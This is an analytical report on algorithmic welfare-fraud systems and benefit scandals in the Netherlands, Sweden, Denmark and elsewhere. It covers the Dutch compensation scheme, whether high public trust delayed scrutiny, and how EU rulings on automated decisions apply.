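Some checks are necessary, and investigating someone who is later cleared is not always an injustice. But an agency that counts only the money it recovers will see almost no downside to an investigation that finds nothing. It could also record how long cleared people waited and how often it had checked them before, and compare these figures across groups.

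## What happened after exposure: repayment, fines and responsibility

Of the four cases, only the Dutch one has led to a large compensation scheme. The government expected several thousand victims when it decided on the scheme in 2020, but 44,000 people received money, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers to parliament published on berthub.eu. That is roughly €157,000 per recipient, but the average payment was lower because the total also includes costs such as administration and help with debts.

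### From registration to a claim for further damage

Parents had to register by the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did so, according to a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. UHT, an agency created to handle their cases, first quickly checked whether each parent seemed to be a victim. Those who passed received €30,000, regardless of how much they had lost.

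A caseworker then carried out a full assessment, reviewing each benefit year and hearing the parent's account. A parent assessed at €45,000 received another €15,000, while one assessed at €8,000 kept the whole €30,000. Parents who had failed the first check also got a full assessment. By March 2026, almost 70,000 parents had received a decision from the full assessment and almost 14,000 had objected to a rejection, according to Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate's copy of the government's answers.

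Parents who had lost more than this, for example because they had to sell their home or could not work, could claim for further damage. This stage has gone worst. A committee originally assessed the claims, but the government estimated that it would need another ten to twenty years to get through them. Parents can now choose between three other routes:

| Route | How it sets the amount | Speed in autumn 2026 |
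|---|---|---|
| SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien | The parent tells their story and the foundation works out the damage | An offer takes about three months, after a wait of up to 180 days |
| MijnHerstel, the finance ministry's online portal | The parent indicates which kinds of damage apply, and each has a fixed sum | An offer takes about one month |
| Individual calculation | The parent provides evidence of the actual loss and its cause | Opened in late September, no estimate yet |

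Moinat cited the newspaper *Trouw* for the 180-day figure in the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The other waiting times are from Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Four in five parents choose SGH even though it is slower. They may prefer to tell their story to someone outside the ministry whose officials once treated them as fraudsters.

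In September the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. It had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take two years at 300 a month even if no more arrived. The target may have become easier to meet. In July the target was to compensate every parent by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010 describes it as making every parent an offer by then, which a parent can still refuse.

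The government's September 2026 progress report says that MijnHerstel has sped up (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). This seems optimistic. By early July, about 2,300 parents had signed up there and about 75 had signed a settlement (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Across all routes, some 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision, and in mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of their claims (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026).

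### Were 20,000 parents compensated by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients had never been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos. UHT had recognised these parents because it accepted that the benefits office had stopped their money without writing to them first, which counted as bias. But the office had kept records of its letters. According to NRC's sources, senior officials and politicians knew this and prevented caseworkers from using the records, partly because they feared accusations of mistreating parents again. A government audit shared with parliament in February 2026 had found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

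The ministry at first said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file, and did not explicitly deny the story. Three weeks later Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the scheme, called the report incorrect and incomplete. The office's managers had set aside her 2017 memo about CAF 11. Palmen argued that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. UHT had also never recorded a missing letter as a separate ground for compensation, and many parents had several grounds.

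The second argument is better, because a parent who received a letter may still have faced an excessive demand for documents or lost the benefit over something minor, and both count as signs of bias under the scheme. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the government's answers a week later, in which Eerenberg (2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)*) described the records as covering both the letters sent and the replies received.

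NRC's figure is plausible but uncertain. About 34,000 parents had received recognition for bias in at least one year, so NRC's 20,000 would make up almost 60% of that group if all of them belong to it. By the end of June, the State had used the letter records in eight civil cases. In each case it found letters asking for information, although the parent had received compensation for a missing letter. These cases are weak evidence about other parents, because the State had a reason to present the records only where they supported its case.

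Palmen refused to reassess parents because it would be impractical, cause great unrest and break a promise not to reopen their cases. These are good reasons not to reassess everyone, but UHT could check a random sample of 400 of the 34,000 parents and estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points. It could guarantee that those parents keep their money, which is already government policy. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the government has no plan to find out how much it paid by mistake, and the parents who received those payments can still claim for further damage.

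### Why missing files caused errors in both directions

The government designed the scheme in 2020 around the parents in the CAF investigations. Officials had handled those cases by hand and kept no central record of letters. A much larger group of parents had received letters from a partly automated system, which kept better records than the officials had. But the government assumed that the records for this group were equally poor and decided to rely on the parent's account.

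In a hypothetical case, 100 parents say they never got a letter, but 60 of them did. The records show a letter for 50 of those 60. They also show one for 5 of the other 40, because those 5 letters were sent but lost in the post.

| Rule | Wrongly compensated | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the parent | 60 | 0 |
| Refuse if the records show a letter | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse unless the parent proves that no letter came | Almost 0 | Almost 40 |

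The first rule was defensible as long as the government believed it had no usable records, because the third rule would have repeated the original injustice. It became harder to defend once staff reported that records existed. Eerenberg's answers confirm that staff had warned before 2024 that the policy was too generous and that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing. One employee also pointed out that data existed on letters sent in a certain period. Each time, the government reaffirmed its policy or changed it slightly. It asked for the audit after a more specific warning in the summer of 2024, and began using the records in court in February 2026.

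According to NRC's sources, help for real victims took longer because UHT had wrongly recognised other parents as victims.

It is less clear how many real victims UHT turned away. According to the answers on berthub.eu, 14,805 parents failed the first check but were recognised in the full assessment, about a third of all recipients. Either the first check missed many victims or the full assessment recognised too many people, and this figure is consistent with both.

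A parent who wants to challenge a rejection needs the file. In a March 2026 debate (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*), the MP Jimmy Dijk recalled that parents had asked for their files on 11 November 2019 and that Snel had promised them within a month. Parliament was still debating why parents did not have them more than six years later.

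### The rulings of 25 November 2026

One of the Council of State's two interim rulings of 25 November 2026 concerned a woman who had applied for the payment meant for parents whom officials had wrongly labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The benefits office refused because it found no such label in its systems, and she had no way to check. The judges had staff demonstrate at the hearing how they searched.

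According to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, does not have to hand over its entire debt-collection file. If it refused a payment plan for a reason other than intent or gross negligence ("Opzet/Grove Schuld"), it must provide the documents that show this. If it finds nothing about a payment plan, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent says. It has ten weeks to make a new decision in the woman's case.

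Missing records therefore helped parents who said they had received no letter but hurt those who said officials had labelled them. The ruling makes it easier for the second group to challenge refusals, although it cannot restore records that no longer exist. It could also affect older refusals, because the office has changed its search method over the years, most recently in March 2026.

The other ruling came from the Hague District Court and concerned the children of one mother. Between 2007 and 2017 the benefits office had reclaimed large sums from her for eight separate years, partly by withholding other benefits, such as those for rent and healthcare. The deductions left the family with less money for current bills, and its debts kept growing. The State had accepted liability towards the mother but not towards the children, who had already received a payment under a separate scheme.

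The court agreed with the State that the rules the office had broken protect the parent who applies for the benefit, so breaking them does not automatically make the State liable to her children. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges governments to consider a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. The children depended on the family's income and the State could have foreseen the hardship, so the court found that the State had breached an unwritten duty of care towards them. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* stresses that the court called the case exceptional and that the ruling does not cover all children of victims. Van Arendonk (2026) notes in *Rechter oordeelt* that this is an interim judgment. The court has not yet determined the damage and has urged the two sides to settle.

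Another court had rejected a similar claim in June. The children's family had received €718,250 in compensation, including €430,250 for the mother. The State produced letters asking her for information, and the court concluded that the children had not shown which decisions were unlawful or why. It did not rule on whether the compensation had been a mistake, which is a question for the administrative courts. Children may therefore find it hard to use the Hague ruling unless they can prove that the office treated their parent unlawfully, even if the parent has received compensation.

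On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about both November rulings (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### Children taken into care

Some victims' children were taken into care. In a letter published on 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government describes them as young people hit by two state interventions, first the wrongful repayment demands and then the removal from home. NL Times goes further, listing the loss of custody among the results of the demands.

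The scandal may well have led to some children being taken into care, since debt can make people lose their homes and severely strain a marriage. But the number of victims' children in care does not show how many are there because of the scandal. The poorest parents generally had the largest debts, and poor families come into contact with child protection more often anyway. Estimating the scandal's effect would require comparing these families with others who had similar incomes and problems but faced no repayment demand. Even a good comparison could not establish whether a particular child was taken into care because of the scandal.

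The government can help these young people without establishing the cause, and in its letter it reports on measures for the whole group. Enneking (2026) writes in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill from October 2026 would also keep municipal support for victims available until at least 2030.

### Who bore the consequences

Ministers faced the most visible consequences. Snel resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Rutte won it and led the next government. The resignation therefore did him little harm, though his return was not in itself a failure of accountability, since voters are entitled to re-elect a prime minister who has resigned.

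Senior officials such as Veld and Blokpoel had to explain themselves in public under oath, which Bovens would count as a consequence. But a parliamentary committee cannot discipline civil servants, and the state that employed them had itself failed to act on warnings. Palmen went from ignored adviser to state secretary, yet staff warnings about the letter records met much the same response as her memo had.

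The 2020 parliamentary committee severely criticised the administrative judges, including those of the Council of State. Dutch judges do not lose their posts over rulings that turn out to be unjust, and for good reason, since they might otherwise hesitate to rule against the government. Parents may still find it hard to accept that the court now deciding how long they must wait for compensation is the one that upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years.

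Software companies played little part in the Dutch case because the benefits office trained its own risk model. In Denmark, ATP set no data protection or human rights requirements for the company that develops its maternity benefit models, so it would have little basis for blaming that company if a model discriminated.

Taxpayers have borne most of the financial cost. The compensation scheme cost about €6.9 billion up to 2025, which is 276 times the €25 million annual budget for the office's drive against fraud.

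### When the state fines itself

The data protection authority fined the finance ministry twice, once for its use of nationality data and once for the fraud list. The fines totalled €6.45 million, less than a thousandth of what the compensation scheme has cost. The ministry paid them with public money, which went back to the treasury it manages.

A fine might still deter managers if it came out of their own budget. The benefits office's response to its recovery target in 2018 suggests that money mattered to its managers. But if the ministry covers the fine centrally, the managers lose only some reputation. We can't tell from the two fines whether deterrence works, because the Tax Administration had ended the practices before it had to pay.

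A Dutch authority that misses a court deadline normally owes the applicant a penalty payment for each day of delay. In June 2026 the Council of State set these payments at zero for late decisions on claims for further damage, because they were not making the office handling the claims work faster. In August, Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported that two district courts were still imposing them. On 2 December the Council confirmed that the payments would stay at zero until 3 June 2027, calling them counterproductive in the present situation.

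The office still owes €100 a day, up to €15,000, for late decisions on objections. If it had to pay that maximum to all 16,000 parents waiting for a first decision, it would spend €240 million and still have every claim left to decide. The payments failed because the office could not process the claims in time, so their failure does not prove that public bodies ignore financial penalties. A fine is more likely to work where an agency only has to stop doing something, such as storing people's second nationality.

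The Council admitted that its position was in tension with effective legal protection. When parents go to court over a late decision, the court usually orders the office to decide within two weeks. The judges know this is unrealistic, and the office owes nothing if it misses the deadline.

### People who never learn that a model selected them

Dutch parents knew something had happened to them because the office demanded repayment, but a person wrongly selected by a risk model may never find out. Even the Dutch scheme offers such people little, because its five signs of bias cover only how the office treated a parent during and after a check. A foreign parent whom the model picked partly because of nationality, but whom an official then treated correctly, has no claim based on that selection. The €1 million fine for the nationality indicator did not go to these parents either.

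In Sweden, the data protection authority closed its case against the Social Insurance Agency without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of their data, but a parent would have to prove that the use was unlawful and that it caused the damage. A finding by the regulator would have helped prove that the use was unlawful. Without one, the parent would have to make that case against an agency that refused for years to say how many people its models had flagged.

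Each person's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. If a delayed payment cost each of 5,000 parents 2,000 kronor in late fees, the total damage would be 10 million kronor, but no single parent would sensibly hire a lawyer over it. The agency could instead write to the people its model selected and offer to review their cases. It must have known who they were in 2017, since the inspectorate obtained the results of the investigations into them, but it may no longer have the names.

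In Denmark that opportunity disappears quickly, because Udbetaling Danmark continually overwrites its information on high-risk cases. In the three checks it reported on for 2023, the control team took 1,414 cases from the models' lists and dropped 564 before opening an investigation. The people in those 564 cases probably never heard that they had been selected, whereas those under investigation in Copenhagen received a letter.

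The authority could solve this without keeping old scores. When it closes a case, it could tell the person that software had selected them and what the check found. This would reveal little to a fraudster, and it would give someone the authority has cleared three times a reason to complain.

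## Did high trust in government delay scrutiny?

In all four cases, warnings came early but had little effect for years. One possible explanation is that people in these countries trust the state too readily. On this account, residents, judges, politicians and journalists believe that public agencies usually act correctly, so they presume the agency is right in any particular dispute. They discount warnings, and nobody checks until the harm is extensive.

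Each step in this chain needs its own evidence. Surveys from the years in question can show how much people trusted an agency. Showing that a judge or minister presumed the agency was right requires records of what they knew and how they reacted. Blaming trust for the delay requires comparing these cases with similar ones in less trusting countries, since agencies everywhere may ignore warnings for years.

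### Trust in courts and trust in agencies

The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports on a survey from autumn 2025 in 33 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It counts people as trusting an institution if they rate it at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Share who trust the | Netherlands | Denmark | Sweden | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 39% | 44% | 42% | 40% |
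| National parliament | 38% | 45% | 44% | 37% |
| National civil service | 47% | 43% | 41% | 46% |
| Local government | 54% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Police | 73% | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Courts | 70% | 77% | 65% | 54% |

People in all three countries have unusually high trust in the courts and the police. But their trust in the national government is close to average, and Danes and Swedes trust the civil service slightly less than people elsewhere do. With about 2,000 respondents per country, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. The survey has no question specifically about benefit agencies, but they are more like the civil service than like the courts. The reputation for high trust therefore applies more to the judges who reviewed welfare decisions than to the officials who made them.

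Of the three countries, the Netherlands fits the "high-trust" label least well, because the Dutch trust other people and judges much more than they trust politicians. Trust in the national government fell by five percentage points between 2021 and 2023 and by another five by 2025. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* puts trust in politicians at 21% and in the House of Representatives at 25%. By contrast, 77% of Dutch people trusted other people in 2023, according to the OECD's country note for the Netherlands (2024).

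Denmark looks far more trusting in Eurobarometer (2024), the European Union's regular opinion poll. In autumn 2024, 58% of Danes tended to trust their government, compared with 33% across the EU. The OECD's figure for Denmark is lower partly because its scale has a neutral midpoint, while Eurobarometer asks people whether they tend to trust the government or not. Danes also stand out more among EU countries than among OECD members. A survey by the EU agency Eurofound, summarised by Euronews (2026), found that trust in national governments averaged only 3.6 out of 10 across the EU.

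All these figures were collected too late to test the first step properly. The OECD first ran its survey in 2021. By then, the Dutch office had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency had been scoring parents for eight years.

### The people most often flagged trust less

National averages also hide large differences between groups. According to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 35% of people with financial worries trust their national government, compared with 53% of those without. Trust is 34% among people who did not finish upper secondary school and 48% among those with a higher degree. Among people who say they belong to a group that suffers discrimination, 31% trust the government, compared with 45% of others. Women trust it somewhat less than men.

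These groups resemble those the Swedish model selected more often: low earners, people without a degree, people with a foreign background and women. The match is imperfect because the percentages are OECD averages. The survey also has no question about the grounds on which people feel discriminated against, so it provides no figure for migrants.

If the people under investigation trust the state less than others do, their own trust probably didn't keep them quiet. Low trust could even have delayed exposure, because people who expect no one to listen have little reason to complain. Trust in government is 22% among people who feel they have no say in what it does and 69% among those who feel they have a say. In Denmark this gap is 57 percentage points, one of the widest in the survey. These figures show an association, so they can't establish whether feeling unheard lowers trust or low trust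 makes people feel unheard.

High trust in government is more likely to have delayed scrutiny among people who weren't claiming benefits. People who have never had to prove their childcare costs may find it hard to believe that an office would demand €10,000 over a missing receipt. They may also misjudge how claimants feel, as the study of benefit recipients' trust in AI found.

### Does trust make people accept automated decisions?

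The best-known comparison gives the hypothesis some support. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automating public administration*, surveyed attitudes towards automated decisions in Estonia, Sweden and Germany, and found that Estonians and Swedes were more positive than Germans. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the researchers thought cultural differences and differing levels of trust in the authorities could explain this.

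The OECD's figures only partly fit the second explanation. In 2023, 43% of Swedes, 38% of Estonians and 36% of Germans trusted their national government, which is the expected order. But 50% of Germans trusted the civil service, compared with 42% of Swedes. If trust in the officials who run the software were decisive, Germans should have been more positive than Swedes. Three countries are also too few to separate trust from other differences, such as how long people have been using digital public services.

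Research within a single country avoids this problem. *When citizens meet the chatbot* describes survey experiments in Estonia. Participants read short descriptions of government chatbots and reported whether they would use them. Their answers were related to their trust in technology and to how useful they thought the chatbot would be, but not to their trust in government. Trust in government might matter more for welfare decisions, because software that cuts a benefit is much more threatening than a chatbot that answers questions.

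*Algorithmic governance* (2025) examined a weightier subject, child protection decisions, with 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland. Both groups considered the use of algorithms more legitimate when the system was transparent and a human kept discretion over the decision. Finland is a good place to test the hypothesis because 68% of its people trust the civil service, a higher share than in Sweden, Denmark or the Netherlands. Even there, citizens' approval of automation evidently depended on the safeguards.

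But participants in such an experiment respond to a description of human discretion, and they can't check whether the official has the time or information to use it. The Swedish agency and Udbetaling Danmark both answered criticism by pointing out that humans decide. If the public gives such statements the same weight as the participants did, the statements may calm critics even where the human review is weak.

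The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people believe AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer expect governments to apply appropriate safeguards such as fairness and human oversight.

### How long exposure took in six countries

Three foreign cases help to test whether long delays happen only in high-trust states. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with tax office figures for people's annual income. It assumed that people had earned the money evenly over the year's 26 fortnights unless they proved otherwise. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on unemployment benefit would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. The government could then demand repayment of money the person had been entitled to. The government's own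 lawyers had doubted in 2014 that this averaging was lawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

France's family-benefit fund, CNAF, scores households on their risk of being overpaid, and a low income raises the score. In Spain, a program called BOSCO determines who is entitled to a discount on electricity bills. In 2019 the Spanish journalism organisation Civio revealed that errors in BOSCO kept eligible people from getting the discount, as its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts.

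In the table, "exposure" means that an outside body or journalists publicly identified a serious problem:

| Case | Start of use | First documented warning | Public exposure | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, all-or-nothing rule | 2009 | 2012 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Netherlands, nationality in the risk model | 2013 | 2017 | By 2020 | 2018 |
| Sweden, parental allowance model | 2013 | 2016 | 2018 (inspectorate), 2024 (press) | 2025 |
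| Sweden, Trelleborg | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | None reported |
| Denmark, benefit-fraud models | After 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | None reported |
| Australia, Robodebt | 2015–16 | 2014 | Around the end of 2016 | 2019 |
| France, family-benefit scoring | Around 2011 | 2017 | 2023 | Still in use in late 2024 |
| Spain, BOSCO | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | None reported |

Several of these dates are debatable. The Danish think tank Justitia published its criticism in 2019, so one could date exposure there five years earlier. The Dutch office adopted its strict reading in 2009 against part of its lawyer's advice, and some would call that advice the first warning. The office dropped the nationality indicator before the public learned of it, so scrutiny did not end its use.

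Trust does not predict these delays. In 2025, 51% of Australians trusted their national government and 60% trusted the civil service, more than in any of the three main countries, but Robodebt became a public controversy within about a year of its full introduction. In France, only 22% trusted the government, and exposure took around twelve years. These figures may be a poor guide to earlier years, since French trust fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2025. Still, the French case shows that low trust in government does not necessarily lead to quick exposure.

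The delays seem to depend more on whether the software's mistakes reached people in a form they could recognise. Robodebt sent people debt notices and BOSCO refused them a discount, and both became public within about two years. The risk scores in Sweden, Denmark and France only determined whom officials investigated, and journalists or campaigners took roughly nine to twelve years to expose them. The Dutch repayment demands are an exception, because exposure was slow even though parents knew at once that they were affected. Parents could not know how many others were in the same position, and officials treated each complaint as a case of fraud. The only evidence for this pattern is the eight rows that suggested it, so it would have to hold in other cases before anyone should rely on it.

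The table also leaves out failures that nobody has found. Suppose a high-trust country and a low-trust country each have ten faulty systems. Journalists in the high-trust country expose two of them after three years and never discover the other eight, while journalists in the low-trust country expose all ten after an average of five years. A list of known scandals would make the high-trust country look quicker, although most of its failures remain hidden. The known cases can disprove the claim that long delays occur only where trust is high, but they can't be used to measure how much trust contributes to delay.

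### Who trusted whom

The records contain examples of people presuming an agency was right. State secretary Wiebes became suspicious of the De Parel case in 2016 but dropped the suspicion after the officials handling it described the parents' misconduct. His successor, Snel, accepted an assurance that the office had changed its procedure. In the Gothenburg school case, the court required Charlotta Kronblad to disprove statements for which the city had offered no evidence.

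In each example, someone in authority relied on officials, which is different from public trust in the state. Ministers everywhere depend on civil servants for information, whether or not voters trust either of them. Dutch officials also markedly distrusted parents, which explains at least as much of the delay as anyone's faith in the benefits office. A minister who believes that most complaints come from cheats will discount them even if he doesn't think highly of his own department.

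Public goodwill is easiest to see in Trelleborg. In *Re-humanising automated decision-making* (Ruckenstein, Lomborg and Hansen, 2020), Kaun describes how the municipality prided itself on being at the forefront of automation. In 2017, the year it introduced the software, 450 residents stopped relying on social assistance, compared with about 168 five years earlier. Journalists and the municipality attributed part of this increase to a wider programme for getting people into work. The number of caseworkers handling applications fell from eleven to three. Other municipalities began copying the model before anyone had settled whether it was lawful. They may have presumed that Trelleborg had checked the law, or they may simply have wanted to cut staff costs.

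Vinge and Fjaestad write that Sweden's view of itself as both digital and open is only partly accurate. They attribute most algorithm scandals to democratic institutions that were unprepared or failed to take responsibility. A flattering self-image might well make institutions slower to prepare, but Vinge and Fjaestad do not test this.

### Secrecy and the fight against fraud

Secrecy has a more direct connection to the delay than trust does, because the refusals to release records can be dated. Lighthouse Reports sent records requests in nine countries and found the Swedish Social Insurance Agency the least transparent by a large margin. The agency refused requests from October 2021 until shortly before the journalists published their results in November 2024, which accounts for about three of the eleven years between the model's introduction and its exposure in the press.

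That leaves eight years to explain. For the last three, the agency kept using the model even though the inspectorate's finding that it failed the standard of equal treatment was public. This part of the Swedish case fits the trust hypothesis best, because every newspaper and member of parliament had access to the inspectorate's report, yet the agency could reject it without serious consequences. But the report was technical and concerned a little-known procedure, so it may have gone largely unread. Counting the news articles and parliamentary questions that followed it, and reading how journalists and members of parliament treated the agency's denial, would help to distinguish indifference from trust.

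Anti-fraud politics gave agencies a reason to carry on after a warning. Swedish media published the agency's estimate that parents defrauded it of some 800 million kronor a year, and according to Lighthouse Reports the estimate helped to justify bigger budgets and new legal powers. The figure depended on counting any two-day mistake as intentional, which a reporter could have found in the agency's memo. Journalists did give the agency the benefit of the doubt here, but newspapers in less trusting countries also print official statistics without examining them, so this may not be a specifically Swedish weakness.

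In the Netherlands, the benefits office had a recovery target to meet. Australia's government had budgeted for money from Robodebt, and it kept the scheme going for almost three years after the public outcry began. The Swedish agency dropped its model about eight months after the press reports. Pressure to recover money explains well why Robodebt took so long to end, but it explains much less about why the Swedish and French models stayed out of the news for so long.

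### Claimants, judges and inspectors

Sweden's average trust in government cannot explain why scrutiny came much faster in one Swedish case than in another. When Gothenburg's software assigned children to the wrong schools in 2020, parents noticed within hours, one of them sued within weeks, and the city's auditors had confirmed the main errors by March 2021. Parents on temporary parental allowance waited more than a decade for anyone to publish the error rates.

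Two other things can explain the difference in scrutiny. The school placements affected all kinds of families, including a former lawyer's, whereas the Swedish risk model concentrated on people with low incomes and little education. The placements were also visible on a map. We can't tell from Gothenburg which mattered more, because both were present. The demands sent to the Dutch parents were also very visible, but the parents were often poor, and their eight-year wait suggests that visibility alone is not enough.

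Courts contributed to the delay in the Netherlands, but they were less deferential overall than this suggests. The Council of State accepted the strict reading of the benefits law until 2019. A few months later, another Dutch court struck down the legislation on SyRI, and a Swedish court ordered Trelleborg to release its source code. The Council of State had also based its position on the wording of the statute, which is deference to parliament more than to the benefits office. Since 70% of Dutch people trust the courts, its rulings may have persuaded journalists and politicians that the benefits office's demands were just, but nobody appears to have measured this possible effect of trust.

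The remaining explanation is that oversight bodies lacked expertise. AUTO-WELF, a research project on automated welfare in eight European countries, including Denmark and Sweden, concludes that auditors, data protection authorities, equality bodies and ombudsmen often lack the resources or the mix of skills to assess such systems. This could explain why the Danish data protection authority never investigated the fraud models. It explains less in Sweden, where the inspectorate had the skill to test the model and did so in 2018, but had no power to make the agency act. The agency's own data protection officer questioned the legal basis in 2020.

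High public trust was probably not the main cause of the delays. People under suspicion trusted the state less than average, trust in the agencies was ordinary, and scrutiny took as long in France as in Sweden. The hidden selection of cases, claimants in a weak position, and supervisors without power explain more of what happened. Trust among ministers, judges and reporters may still have contributed, but surveys of the public cannot detect it.

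### Whether openness made exposure possible

These states' failures may be well known because their institutions are good at revealing them. The Swedish case offers some support for this. The journalists could calculate error rates only because the agency had checked a random sample and an independent inspectorate released the results under the law on public access. Many countries would have lacked the sample, the inspectorate or the right of access.

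Disputes over source code suggest the same. Freddi Ramel requested Trelleborg's code in autumn 2019 and won in court in February 2020. In Spain, courts blocked publication of BOSCO's code until the Supreme Court granted Civio access in 2025, after six years of legal battles with the administration. Civio had already found the errors in BOSCO by 2019, so it did not need the code to expose them. It is now examining whether the program contains others.

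This defence is a stronger argument for particular institutions than for trust itself. The inspectorate's data, the Dutch parliamentary hearings and Denmark's ombudsman all helped because someone had the power to demand or release information. The Swedish law that opened Trelleborg's code to the public also let the Social Insurance Agency refuse dozens of requests. The journalists succeeded because a second authority happened to hold a copy of the data, and no such copy has emerged for later years of the model.

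The OECD treats trust and criticism as compatible. It describes the pattern in which people trust courts more than politicians as "skeptical trust", meaning that they judge each institution by whether it meets their expectations. A public that trusts its auditors and inspectors for good reason should take their warnings more seriously. The Dutch Ombudsman's 2017 report and the Swedish inspectorate's 2018 report gave such warnings, but the governments and agencies concerned set them aside.

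### What exposure did to trust

Dutch trust in the national government fell from 49% in 2021 to 39% in 2025, but it is unclear how much of this fall the benefits scandal caused. Danish trust also fell by five percentage points between 2021 and 2023, according to the OECD's country note for Denmark (2024), although Denmark had no benefits scandal of that size. In several countries, trust rose early in the pandemic and declined afterwards. The later Dutch drop coincided with both the parliamentary inquiry's report in 2024 and the fall of a cabinet in 2025.

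The timing does not suggest a sudden collapse in trust either. Statistics Netherlands recorded a peak in trust in politicians and parliament in 2020, when journalists had been reporting on the affair for years and the parliamentary committee was questioning ministers. The pandemic probably concealed any effect of the scandal. Trust in the courts was 72% in 2023 and 70% in 2025, although the 2020 committee had severely criticised the administrative judges. The OECD has no figures from before the scandal became public, so its data can't show whether trust in the courts had already fallen by 2023.

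The press investigation in Sweden and Amnesty International's report on Denmark both appeared in November 2024, about a year before the latest OECD survey. In that survey, trust in the civil service was one point lower in each country than in 2023, a change well within the margin of error.

National surveys are poorly suited to measuring how the scandal affected trust among the people it harmed. About 69,500 Dutch parents registered as victims, roughly half a percent of the country's adults, so a sample of 2,000 would include around ten of them. Even if all 69,500 had stopped trusting the government, the national figure would have fallen by half a percentage point at most. Researchers would have to survey registered parents separately and compare them with families who had similar incomes but never received a repayment demand.

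## Would today's rules have caught these failures?

Most people selected by the risk models had no way of knowing it, and the supervisors who might have helped them often lacked either information or power. Several newer rules address these weaknesses. They are worth checking against what went wrong because earlier rules did little. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency kept using its parental allowance model for seven years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

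### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the factors and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have no protection, because the lender cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

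This weakens the defence that an official always decides. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that Article 22 did not cover the benefits office's risk model, because an official reviewed every selected case. But that review began only after the model had selected the parent, and the office could delay a payment in the meantime.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on which decision a court looks at. In the Danish check on pensioners abroad, staff relied heavily on the model when choosing whom to investigate. They evidently relied on it much less when deciding what people should receive, since few investigations ended in a decision to stop or reduce a pension. Article 22 would cover the choice of whom to investigate only if an investigation affects people about as seriously as a legal decision does. The Swedish agency's control investigations might be serious enough,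 because investigators could question neighbours and delay payments. A check that an official completes using the registers, without the pensioner noticing, probably would not be.

Winning such a case would not end risk scoring, because national law can still authorise it. The parent would gain a right to information about the model, though the GDPR lets countries restrict that right for purposes including social security. Information about one parent's score also would not have shown that the Swedish model flagged women more often than men.

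Trelleborg's case is simpler. Its software issued decisions by itself, so Article 22 applied regardless of the SCHUFA ruling. Swedish law gave municipalities no clear authority to automate such decisions until 2022, so Trelleborg was probably in breach of the GDPR for about four years. A union economist and a journalist, rather than a regulator, pursued the matter.

### What an explanation must contain

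The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

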